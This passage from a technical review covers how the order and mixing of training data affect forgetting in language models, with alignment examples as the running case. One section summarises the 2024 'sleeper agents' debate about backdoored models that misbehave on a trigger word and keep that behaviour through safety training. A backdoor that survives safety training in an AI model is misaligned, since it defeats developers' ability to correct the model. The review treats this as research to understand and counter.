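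That bound is useless for a model with billions of parameters. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on d and showed that forgetting shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4). They also proved that a random order is enough without repetition if the sequence is long. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) cites a newer bound of 13/√k for random orders. It also shows that rules that choose the next task based on the current parameters can fail catastrophically in a single pass, while random orders do not.

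These results guarantee little for a pipeline with only a few stages, because the bound 13/√k stays above 1 until k reaches 169. They do clarify how sequential and mixed training are related. Evron and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to one SGD step of size 1 on a modified loss. Sequential training on many tasks in random order is therefore a coarse form of SGD in which each "example" is an entire task. A three-stage pipeline amounts to three such steps, and their order is not random.

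The regression theorems also assume that the tasks don't contradict each other. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, dropped this assumption for a linear classifier trained for a fixed number of gradient steps on each task. When the tasks repeat in a cycle, the classifier converges to the minimum of the joint loss even if no classifier gets every task right. Training on separate blocks of data can therefore reach the same solution as training on mixed batches, but only if the trainer keeps returning to each block.

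### Preference training and fine-tuning, one after the other or together

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared sequential and mixed training of language models in theory and in experiments. For preference training, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their proof covers DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, as when a developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on new material, and assumes that only the model's last layer can change.

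The paper measures success by a weighted loss, λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT. It proves that on some datasets sequential training never gets close to the minimum of this loss, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, however many steps each stage has. The paper's alternative, ALRIGHT, trains at each step on preference data with probability λ and on fine-tuning data otherwise. For any datasets that meet a mild condition, the gap between its loss and the minimum shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T over T steps.

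The negative half of this result proves only that bad datasets exist, and the one-parameter model already behaves like one. After a long task stage, its mixture loss is p²/2 above the minimum. This gap is 0.125 when both losses have equal weight but 0.00125 when alignment has a weight of 5%, so even a permanent gap can be small by this measure. Experiments are needed to determine how often real data behave this way.

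Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers for DPO and a collection of GPT-4's answers to instructions for fine-tuning. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with reference answers from the preference data. Models trained sequentially won 57% to 66% of these comparisons, depending on how training was divided between the two datasets, while models trained with ALRIGHT won 86% to 88%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, differed much less. Sequential training scored 73% in all three settings, and ALRIGHT scored 73% to 76%.

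Another form of mixed training, which computes both losses at every step, had win rates of 82% to 88%, so the advantage over sequential training doesn't depend on one particular way of mixing. In a separate experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, DPO followed by fine-tuning produced models that favoured the fine-tuning objective even when the DPO stage was five times as long. A longer first stage was a poor substitute for continued exposure to the DPO data, much as in the one-parameter model.

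This is good evidence that joint training can preserve what a model learns from preference data. It is weaker evidence about alignment in particular, because a judge's preferences may reflect style and general quality as well as harmlessness. The fine-tuning data were also ordinary instructions and answers, not chosen to oppose the preferences. A dataset that trained the opposite behaviour could make a compromise between the two objectives much harder to find.

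### Traces of order in real networks

Networks don't always forget as simply as the toy models do. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia models on 100 news articles in a fixed cycle, with ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. During the first pass, the loss on the first article rose steadily as training moved on to others. In the second pass, it rose only until about the sixtieth article and then fell. Before the model returned to the first article, it had already recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

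The recovery disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles in every pass. It was stronger in larger models, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. It also occurred, more weakly, in networks that started from random parameters. Excluding the first pass, the 1-billion-parameter model's average loss on an article just before training on it was 1.03 in the fixed order and 1.51 in shuffled order. The recovery seems to occur partly because the network learns to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so training on one also helps with the next.

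The experiment suggests that a model may retain information even after its loss on that information rises, which is encouraging for attempts to restore a behaviour with little retraining. It doesn't suggest that a model will recover its alignment unaided, because the recovery needed a repeated cycle, which an alignment stage that occurs only once doesn't provide. The experiment also measured memory for particular documents, which is narrower than a way of behaving.

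The order of training data can leave a trace in a model even when it does no visible harm. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about famous people. Every name was replaced with a random alias so that the model could not use knowledge from pretraining. Each person was assigned to one stage, and the six datasets were otherwise alike. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, to distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last. It was right more than 90% of the time, including for people left out of the probe's training.

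They then shuffled the data from all six stages together and trained the model on the mixture for 30 more passes. The probe's accuracy fell only to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues shuffled the data from the beginning, a probe did no better than chance. After a little extra training, a model that had learned the data in two stages could also report with 80% accuracy which stage an alias came from.

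If an alignment stage leaves a similar mark, a model could in principle treat what it learned there differently from the rest, and later mixing might not fully remove the mark. This is a reason to mix early. But the experiment does not show that models use this information without being trained to, and its facts about aliased celebrities were fairly artificial data.

The most extreme result on order comes from the modular-arithmetic experiment in which LeDoux trained a small transformer on the same examples in different orders. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible ones. The network reached 99.5% test accuracy after 487 passes when the pairs were sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99. With a single random order, repeated in every pass, it took 659 passes. With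 a fresh shuffle before each pass, the network memorised the training set but still failed on the test set after 5,000 passes. Sorting by the correct answer prevented it from learning even the training set.

LeDoux attributes this to the term −η H_B g_A, which accumulates when the same batches follow each other in every pass and mostly cancels when the order keeps changing. In the sorted run, the strongest periodic pattern in the network's representation of numbers had a frequency of 101 (9,973 divided by 99, rounded). This is evidence that order influenced training, because the frequency comes from the sorting rule, which can't be inferred from any single training example.

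This toy task is unusually favourable to fixed orders, because periodic patterns are exactly what modular addition needs. LeDoux ran the shuffled baseline with only one random seed. In a smaller version with a modulus of 97 instead of 9,973 and 26.5% of all pairs in the training set, shuffled training also succeeded, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster. The result shows that order can matter, but it gives no reason to expect that a carefully chosen order would beat shuffling in a language model that sees most of its data once or twice.

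### The 2024 dispute over data order

Alignment researchers argued about how much the order of training matters in January 2024, after Hubinger and colleagues published an experiment on "sleeper agents". These were language models trained to behave badly when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the word "deployment", and well otherwise. Ordinary safety training, with prompts that lacked the trigger, did not remove the bad behaviour.

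Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) described an objection to treating this as a surprise and credited its outline to the blogger Nostalgebraist. According to the objection, the order of training data doesn't really matter unless a model is so small that it has to overwrite old data to fit the new. Teaching a model to misbehave after a trigger and then to behave well without one should therefore give the same result as teaching both lessons in a single session. The model learns both lessons because they are compatible.

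Other participants in the forum discussions pointed to fine-tuning as an obvious counterexample to the idea that the order of training data doesn't matter. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, and a comparatively short final stage turns it into a helpful assistant. About a hundred further steps could reportedly strip Llama 2 of its safety training. If order had no effect, it would be hard to explain how so little data could outweigh everything that came before.

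Defenders of the objection replied that fine-tuning uses a special chat format, and a model can learn that text in this format continues with a helpful reply, just as it learns that a line of computer code continues with more code. The model keeps the rest of what it learned in pretraining, and strange prompts sometimes brought this out in ChatGPT. Llama 2 was different because its original safety training and the later fine-tuning taught opposite answers in the same format. On this view, order matters when training pairs the same context with contradictory continuations, and hardly at all when the contexts differ. As evidence, they noted that the passages a 12-billion-parameter model could reproduce word for word came evenly from all parts of its pretraining. In a contrary result, a model forgot random strings over time, but it had only 110 million parameters.

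The inner product of the gradients helps show what is right about this view. Two opposite answers to the same prompt push the same output probabilities in opposite directions, so their gradients conflict, and the model ends up giving the answer from the last stage. Gradients for different prompts conflict only to the extent that the network uses the same parameters for both, and a large network can use largely separate parameters for many prompts.

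But order can matter even without contradictions. In the two-parameter model, the task and alignment losses have a common solution, yet training on task data alone leads away from it. The worst-case sequences for linear regression also contain no contradictions. When contradictions do occur, their effects can spread beyond the original context. In the colour-naming experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, the new labels contradicted the old ones for only one category of words, but accuracy collapsed on all the others. Many of developers' concerns involve this kind of spread, where a model learns to cut corners in one setting and might then do so in another.

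The objection seems right for the sleeper agents themselves. The models already behaved well without the trigger, so the safety examples had a low loss and a small gradient, and changed the models little. Mixing the same two datasets from the start would not have solved this, because none of the safety examples showed good behaviour after the trigger.

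## Ways to compose a batch and their costs

If 5% of the training examples are alignment examples, every batch of 1,024 can contain about 51 of them, one batch in twenty can contain nothing else, or a single block of them can take up a twentieth of the run. These three options use the same data in the same proportions, but they differ in how noisy each training step is, how long the model trains without an alignment example, and how much work they create for the engineers who run the data pipeline.

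### Random draws from the mixture

The simplest loader draws each example in a batch independently from the mixture, so the number of alignment examples varies around an average of pB. With B = 1,024 and p = 5%, the average is 51, and about 95% of batches contain between 37 and 65. With p = 0.1%, the average is about one, and the fraction of batches that contain none is (1 − p)^B, or 36%. Over 100,000 steps, the longest run of batches without an alignment example would be about 11.

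This variation adds noise to the gradient. With g_align and g_task as before, let v be the variance of a single example's gradient around the average for its source (assumed here to be the same for both). The variance of the batch gradient is

v/B + p(1 − p)‖g_align − g_task‖²/B

The term v/B comes from differences among examples of the same kind. The other term comes from chance variation in how many examples of each kind the batch contains.

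Random draws need little engineering. A trainer can shuffle both sources into one dataset beforehand and read it from start to end.

### Fixed quotas

A fixed-quota batch always has the same number of alignment examples, so the between-source term disappears and only v/B remains. Zhao and Zhang (2014) proposed a general version of this method in *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling*. The trainer sorts the dataset into clusters of similar examples and draws a set number from each.

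Fixed quotas usually reduce noise only slightly. If v is 1,000, the squared distance between the two average gradients is 100, B = 1,024 and p = 5%, the variance is 0.981 with random draws and 0.977 with fixed quotas, a difference of half a percent. A better reason to use quotas is that every batch then contains alignment examples.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, compared several ways of applying a given mixture of 17 text collections. Fixed quotas reached a lower validation loss than either whole batches from one collection or batches with equal numbers from every collection and a weighted loss. They did not test random draws. Their method also adjusted the shares during training, which makes noisy batches more harmful than in a run with fixed shares.

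Their quotas round pB, the source's share times the batch size, down to a whole number. In a batch of 500 sequences, roughly the size Olmo 3 used in pretraining, a source with a share below 0.2% would never appear. A loader can avoid this by carrying the fraction over to the next batch.

Quotas also let a trainer decide separately how often to draw from a source and how much its loss counts, as Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*. If the loss keeps its weights of p and 1 − p while the batch contains b_align alignment examples and b_task others, the variance is

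p² · v_align/b_align + (1 − p)² · v_task/b_task

Gradient noise is lowest when each source gets places in the batch in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its gradients. If the alignment data has a weight p of 5% and its gradients have three times the standard deviation of task gradients, the best batch has 13.6% alignment examples, each counted at 0.37 of its usual weight. The noise is then 14% lower than with a 5% quota. Near-copies of one refusal would need fewer places because their gradients are similar.

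Drawing too many alignment examples can increase the noise. With equal variances and a 5% weight, filling half of the batch with alignment examples raises the noise by 81%, because too few places remain for the task data. This may partly explain why equal numbers with a weighted loss did poorly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Salmani and colleagues tested their allocation only on small models. It helped in linear and logistic regression but not in a small network that classified handwritten digits, where the two sources had similar gradient variance.

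Quotas require a separate reader for each source. *MegaScale-Data* (2025) describes loaders whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of sources, which can run into the hundreds, though a single alignment source would add little. Changing the quotas during training is harder because, according to *DomainPilot* (2026), it disrupts the sequential reading that data pipelines rely on and can leave processors idle until data arrives.

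### Alternating whole batches

A loader can also fill each batch from a single source, so that a share p of the batches contains only alignment examples. This is convenient when the sources differ in format. MosaicML's *Mixing Datasets*, the documentation for a data-loading library, describes settings for random draws, fixed quotas and single-source batches, and recommends single-source batches for data of different shapes or sizes.

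*SAIL-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) argues that drawing each batch from one dataset also reduces gradient variance, since a mixed batch has only a few examples from each. That is true of the noise around the chosen dataset's own gradient. Around the gradient of the mixture, the variance is

v/B + p(1 − p)‖g_align − g_task‖²

The between-source term is no longer divided by B, so a larger batch does not reduce it. In the numerical example, the total rises from 0.98 to 5.73.

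The gaps between alignment examples are also longer. If the loader picks the source of each batch at random, with probability p of choosing alignment data, the longest gap in 100,000 steps would be around 170 batches for p = 5% and around 5,000 for p = 0.1%. A fixed cycle limits these gaps to 19 and 999 batches.

Ray's *Weighted Dataset Mixing*, the documentation for a framework that distributes computing over many machines, describes a compromise. The loader reads blocks of rows, each from a single dataset, and always takes the next block from the dataset furthest behind its target. If the blocks are equal in size and the weights are 90% and 10%, every ten consecutive blocks include at least one from the dataset weighted 10%. A batch assembled from many workers' blocks is therefore mixed, but a single worker may produce batches from only one dataset. Shuffling after mixing brings the result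 close to random draws.

According to Ray's documentation, a dataset that runs out drops from the mixture by default and training continues on the others, so a run with a small alignment set could end with an unplanned task-only stage. Ray also divides computing resources equally between datasets, which can make the larger one a bottleneck when the weights are as uneven as 95% and 5%. The documentation advises keeping weights within about a factor of five of each other, and most of the shares discussed here fall outside that range.

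### Long blocks

Putting all the alignment examples in one block gives sequential training. The squared error of a single step, measured against the mixture's gradient at the same parameters and averaged over the run, is the same as with alternating batches, but the errors take longer to cancel. In the numerical example, the task gradient is 0.5 away from the mixture's gradient, and the alignment gradient is 9.5 away in the opposite direction. With alternating batches, 19 task errors of 0.5 offset one alignment error of 9.5 in every cycle of 20, whereas no alignment batch offsets the task errors during a block of 95,000 task batches.

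| Composition | Squared error of one step, p = 5% | Longest gap in batches, p = 5% | Longest gap in batches, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.981 | 0 | about 11 |
| Fixed quotas | 0.977 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole batches, random order | 5.73 | about 170 | about 5,000 |
| Whole batches, fixed cycle | 5.73 | 19 | 999 |
| One long block | 5.73 | 95,000 | 99,900 |

(The table assumes batches of 1,024 examples, a run of 100,000 steps and, for the long block, that all the task data comes together.)

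A small amount of mixing within a block removes much of the error. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) splits the error of a batch drawn from one cluster into variance and squared bias, which reflects how far the cluster's average gradient is from the intended one. In the example, a task-only batch has a squared bias of 0.25. The squared bias falls to 0.06 when alignment examples make up 2.5% of the batch, half their intended share, and rises again when they exceed that intended share.

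Sorting data can make training look less noisy. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same text in random order and sorted by linguistic measures such as word frequency. Sorting also changed when different sources appeared, with more code early in the word-frequency order and more web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared length of its average. Random order was noisier in models of up to 70 million parameters, but the difference was smaller and less consistent between 160 and 410 million. Low noise alone is not a good reason to use a block, because the gradients in a task-only block can agree closely with each other and still differ from the mixture's gradient.

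Long blocks are the easiest arrangement to manage. Each stage can have its own data format, loss and learning rate, and a developer can redo the alignment stage without repeating the rest of the run.

### Examples, tokens and averaging the loss

A dataset's share of the examples in a batch can differ greatly from its share of the tokens. If 5% of examples are alignment examples of 200 tokens each and the rest have 2,000 tokens each, alignment examples contribute about 0.5% of the tokens.

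The share that matters depends on how the trainer averages the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes two methods. A token mean averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so alignment examples have a weight of 0.5%, their share of the tokens. A sequence mean averages within each example and then across examples, so their weight is 5%, their share of the examples. To give them a 5% weight under a token mean, a developer would have to raise their share of the examples to about 34%.

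Batch composition can also change the weight of examples. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), on speech models, notes that averaging within each batch gives each token more weight when the batch has fewer tokens. With a token mean and random draws, the short alignment examples have a weight of 0.5%. If they are instead grouped into their own batches, one in every twenty, each of those batches counts as much as a batch of long task examples, and their weight returns to 5%. Switching between these batching methods would change the alignment examples' weight about tenfold with the same dataset. Dividing every batch's loss by the same fixed number of tokens prevents this.

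A similar problem can arise inside a single step. Trainers often split a large batch into smaller parts and add up their gradients. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long sequences.

Neither averaging method is always better. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, compared them on versions of Qwen3-8B. Token-level averaging worked better on the base model, while sequence-level averaging did better in most tests on the version that had already undergone alignment training. For data mixing, reporting the actual weight of the alignment examples matters more than the choice of method, because "5% alignment data" could mean weights that differ by a factor of ten in this example.

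### Compute

If p is a share of tokens and the length of the run is fixed, a 5% share displaces 5% of the task data. If the developer instead keeps all the task data, the run grows by 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, the choice is between losing 295 billion tokens of task data and adding 310 billion tokens of training.

The right baseline depends on whether alignment examples displace task data or lengthen the run. If they displace task data, an ordinary run of the same length is a compute-matched baseline, meaning a model trained with the same compute but without the intervention. If they lengthen the run, the baseline should have 5.3% more task data. Otherwise, the comparison ignores the extra compute that mixing uses. The model may also lack skills that the displaced data would have taught, and too many refusal examples can make it refuse harmless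 requests.

In reinforcement learning, a task's share of the prompts is a poor guide to its share of the compute, because much of the compute goes to generating answers. Eight answers of 500 tokens take about a tenth as much compute to generate as eight of 5,000. However, grading honesty with a language model takes far more compute than checking a mathematical result.

### The KL penalty

A developer can also protect behaviour by limiting how much the model changes. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the current stage. The loss becomes

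L_task(θ) + β · average of Σ_y π_θ(y) ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

where y runs over the possible next tokens, π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities under the current and reference models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over token positions in the examples that the penalty covers.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible outputs and that the reference model refuses a harmful request with probability 99%. The penalty is zero if the current model does the same, 0.14 if its probability of refusing has fallen to 90%, and 1.61 if it has fallen to 50%. Its gradient is also zero at the start, so the penalty, like alignment examples that the model has already learned, corrects drift only after it has begun.

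The penalty needs prompts or texts but no target answers, which makes it useful when good demonstrations are scarce. It also preserves the reference model's faults. Applying it to task data can slow the learning of new skills, because they require output probabilities that differ from the reference model's.

The extra computation is a forward pass of the reference model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a reference model of the same size adds about a third to the computation for each token it processes. If the penalty covers every token, the whole run takes about 33% more computation. If it covers 5% of the tokens, the increase is about 1.7%. The reference model also takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

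For a fixed set of texts, a trainer could compute the reference probabilities once and store them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, this takes 200 kilobytes per token of text, or 200 terabytes for a billion tokens. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens takes less space. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so the reference model has to process each of them.

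### Producing and repeating alignment examples

Documents written by a language model are cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens. At that price, the 295 billion tokens needed for a 5% share of Olmo 3's pretraining would cost around $150,000. It is less clear whether a model could write that much text without repeating itself.

Examples that need human judgment take far more work. A 5% share of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples is about 113,000. Writing or checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. Reinforcement learning tasks also need a grader that the model can't easily fool.

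The alternative is to repeat a small set of alignment data. The number of passes is pN/D, where p is the alignment data's share of the run's tokens, N is the number of tokens in the run and D is the number of distinct alignment tokens. For example, a set of 20,000 examples with 200 tokens each has 4 million tokens, so giving it a 1% share of a 10-billion-token run takes 25 passes.

Repetition uses as much compute as new examples but tends to teach less, because the gradients shrink as the model memorises the set.

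### Different losses and environments in one step

Documents, demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks are trained with different losses. A trainer can add their gradients in a single step, but the gradients may differ greatly in size. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that simple mixing of reinforcement learning tasks favours those with large gradients. If alignment examples make up 5% of a batch and their average gradient is a fifth as long as the task gradient, they contribute about 1% of the total gradient length. Developers can adjust the weights or remove conflicting parts of the gradients, but both methods add settings to tune.

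Grouping answers by prompt also reduces the number of prompts in a batch. A batch of 1,024 answers in groups of eight has only 128 prompts. If each prompt has a probability p = 0.1% of being an alignment prompt, 88% of such batches contain no alignment prompt, compared with 36% when all 1,024 examples are independent.

The effective share of alignment prompts falls further as the model learns to behave well. With p = 5%, the batch has about six alignment prompts. If the model behaves well in 99% of its answers to them and the grader gives only pass or fail, 92% of the groups have eight identical rewards and therefore provide no gradient. On average, only about half an alignment group per batch still provides one. If half of the task groups do too, alignment makes up 0.8% of the groups that provide a gradient, instead of 5%. This is reasonable while the model keeps behaving well, but such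 a small sample is slow to correct the rare failures that remain.

Mixed steps are also harder to run. A conversation may finish long before a coding task with many tool calls, and the step can't finish until both are done unless the system allows training on older answers. As a compromise, MosaicML offers an option to give each device data from one source while different devices handle different sources. Each device then processes only one format, but the combined batch is still mixed.

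### Proxy runs and fitted mixing laws

The usual way to choose a share is to train small proxy models on many mixtures, fit a formula to their losses and find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Hu and colleagues describe a common form, in which the loss on each evaluation is a constant plus an exponential of a weighted sum of the shares. With only two sources, this reduces to

loss(p) = c + k · e^(−bp)

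Suppose proxy runs with p = 0, 5% and 10% have alignment losses of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The improvement halves with every five percentage points, so the fitted curve levels off at 0.4, and the predicted loss at p = 20% is 0.45. A similar curve for task loss shows how much it rises with each increase in p. The developer must still decide how much weight to give each loss.

The compute needed for the search depends mostly on the size of the proxies. According to *DomainPilot*, DoReMi, a well-known method, takes three times the compute of the final run. Yuan and colleagues used proxies with only a million parameters. In their comparison, DoReMi took 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations and a regression method called RegMix took 3.1 × 10¹⁸. Both are below 0.4% of the roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations needed to train the final model, with a billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens. Their own method, which adjusts the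 shares while a single proxy trains, took 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

However, the mixture that works best for small proxies may not work best for the final model. In a general test, the final models scored 48.5% on average with the shares found by Yuan and colleagues, 48.2% with RegMix's shares and 45.8% with shares set by hand. In a test built around code and corporate emails, RegMix's shares scored 33.2%, compared with 37.7% for shares set by hand. RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as training grows, but Yuan and colleagues found that the relative importance of some sources reversed with ten times more data.

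### Thresholds for rare sources

A small share of a data source can bring almost no benefit, contrary to another assumption of smooth mixing laws. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birth date or employer. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy when they made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

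Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's run to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy remained near zero. They explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its average loss most by storing whatever saves the most loss per unit of capacity, and below a certain frequency, a biography saves less than more detail about web text would. Their theory predicts a threshold frequency for a single fact of

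f ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.28, and the measured one was 1.15. By the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Two remedies leave the share unchanged. The first is to discard some facts so that the rest appear more often. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. The second is to add compact versions of the same facts. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries equal to 30% of the original tokens increased the number of facts learned 20-fold.

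It is uncertain whether alignment examples have such a threshold. Learning one biography doesn't help with another, but many alignment examples express the same rule, so the rule can be common even when each example is rare. At a 30% share, each of the 320,000 biographies makes up about one token in a million. A rule that appears throughout a 0.1% share of alignment examples is about a thousand times more frequent. The risk is greater for narrow exceptions and for situations that only a few examples cover. Discarding examples would be a poor remedy in those cases, because it removes the variety that helps a model generalise.

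This result is a stronger reason to be cautious about small proxy models. A small model might learn nothing from a share of alignment examples that works well in a larger model, and a developer who trusted the small model would leave those examples out.

### Choosing the share from the current model

OP-MIX, by Hu and colleagues, avoids separate small models and works at several stages of training. When a new dataset arrives, the trainer makes two low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to the current model), one trained on the new data and the other on the old mixture. Averaging the adapters in different proportions imitates training on different mixtures, so each candidate share can be tested with an evaluation instead of a training run. The trainer fits the exponential formula to these evaluations and chooses the best share, with a penalty for straying far from a preset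 mixture. The trainer then discards the adapters and trains the model itself on the chosen mixture.

In pretraining, again with small models, OP-MIX reduced average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 6.3% compared with drawing from the sources in proportion to their size. It matched the best competing method with up to 14% less compute. In midtraining, on the sequence of five text collections that caused severe forgetting without mixing, it performed nearly as well as retraining on all the data together, with up to 66% less compute. Its loss was on average 0.9% above that of the best shares found by a full search. Always using 10% old data gave a loss only 2.9% above that of the best shares.

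For instruction tuning, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use, science and medicine in turn. Ordinary fine-tuning with OP-MIX reached an average accuracy of 60.0%. A method that repeatedly trains the model on its own output reached 60.2% but used about 20 times as much compute. Combining the two reached 61.9%.

Using adapters on the full-size model removes the mismatch between a small proxy and a large target, but it may not reveal a threshold share below which the model fails to learn from the examples. An adapter trained only on alignment examples might learn something that the model would not learn if those examples were 1% of its data. Hu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or choose a share for alignment examples. To choose that share, a developer would have to supply evaluations of the intended behaviour, and the method would pick the share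 that scored best on them.

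## Replaying earlier training data to prevent forgetting

Replay means mixing data from an earlier training stage, or a model-generated substitute for it, into a later stage. Researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other form of mixing, partly because the abilities it protects are easy to measure. In most experiments, the replayed data is general text from pretraining, the new data covers a narrower subject or another language, and success means keeping a low loss on general text or good scores on tests of knowledge. The results apply only indirectly to alignment examples, but they provide quantitative evidence on how small a share of replayed data can work and what happens when replay covers only part of what the model should keep, two questions that the theory left open.

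### What trainers replay and how they measure retention

The simplest method is to store the old data. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) kept earlier training examples on disk and filled a fixed fraction of each batch with random samples from them. Because web text is so plentiful, a trainer can also draw new documents from the old distribution. If the original data is secret, the trainer can use similar public text or generate replay text with a frozen copy of the model.

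Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, replayed both stored and generated data. The project adapted Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's open model with 120 billion parameters, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Three of its nine datasets were replay: 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original post-training data, 8,200 answers that the unmodified model wrote to chat prompts, and about 2,000 of its reasoning traces. These made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were long.

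The old samples have to be in the training data itself. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses supervised fine-tuning of a model that blends an old distribution with a new one. If all the data is new, the best fit gives the old distribution no weight, even though the model could represent both. Adding the old distribution only to the model's side of the loss doesn't change this optimum. If a share p of the training data is old samples, the best blend gives the old distribution weight p, so 5% replay would produce the old behaviour only 5% of the time. Small shares can do better in practice because the right kind of answer is usually clear from the prompt, so a model can learn both kinds.

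Researchers usually measure forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out old text, relative to either the loss before the new stage or the lowest loss so far. Many also use multiple-choice tests. Comparisons have to account for compute too, because if all the new data is kept, 25% replay makes the run about a third longer and 50% replay doubles it.

### One per cent of pretraining text

For short fine-tuning runs, a very small share goes a long way. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, from emails to mathematics problems. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text from 0 to 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. One formula predicted the pretraining loss after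 fine-tuning, with an average error of about 0.5%:

L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text, counted in examples of equal length. The constants A, B, E, α and β depend on the kind of text. In this formula, replay multiplies N by 1 + Bp, so it has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For the mathematics problems, B is about 9,100, so a 1% share of pretraining text has the same effect as making the model 92 times as large. For Wikipedia, B is 287, and the same share is equivalent to making the model four times as large.

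Replay therefore reduces forgetting most where forgetting is worst. When the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens of mathematics problems, the fitted constants give a rise in pretraining loss of about 1.8 without replay and 0.12 with 1% replay. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, the rise is about 0.17 without replay and 0.11 with it. About 0.05 of each figure is the constant E, which replay cannot remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, because training at a higher rate undoes some of the gains from the end of pretraining even when the model sees only pretraining data.

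The number of replayed tokens was also small. In one typical run, the model reached its best loss on the new text after about 1,800 steps, when it had trained on only 600,000 replayed tokens of pretraining text. A small store of old text was enough for short fine-tuning runs. In longer runs, the model trained on the store many times and overfitted to it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. The share of replayed text had little effect on how well the model learned the new text.

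These figures describe each model at the point where its loss on new text was lowest, and the pretraining loss kept rising after that. A skill can also be more fragile than the average loss suggests. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied an adapter that had learned to reason by training repeatedly on the same solutions. In an "answer-only" stress test, further training lowered its score by 72.9 points, or by 39.6 points with a small amount of replay. An adapter that had trained on its data only once lost no points in the same test, even without replay. How the model first learned the skill mattered more than replay, which is a reason for caution when developers plan to repeat a small set of alignment examples many times.

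### Larger shares in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining changes a model more than a short fine-tuning run does, and the share of replayed data matters more. Abbes and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Without replay, the 560-million-parameter model ended with a loss of about 3.3 on validation text from all three languages. The loss was about 3.0 when replayed data made up 50% of each batch, and between the two when it made up 25%. A billion-parameter model without replay did about as well as the smaller model with 50% replay, for similar training compute, but it takes nearly twice as much compute to run. Across model sizes, adding 25% replay was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but raising replay from 25% to 50% was a worse one.

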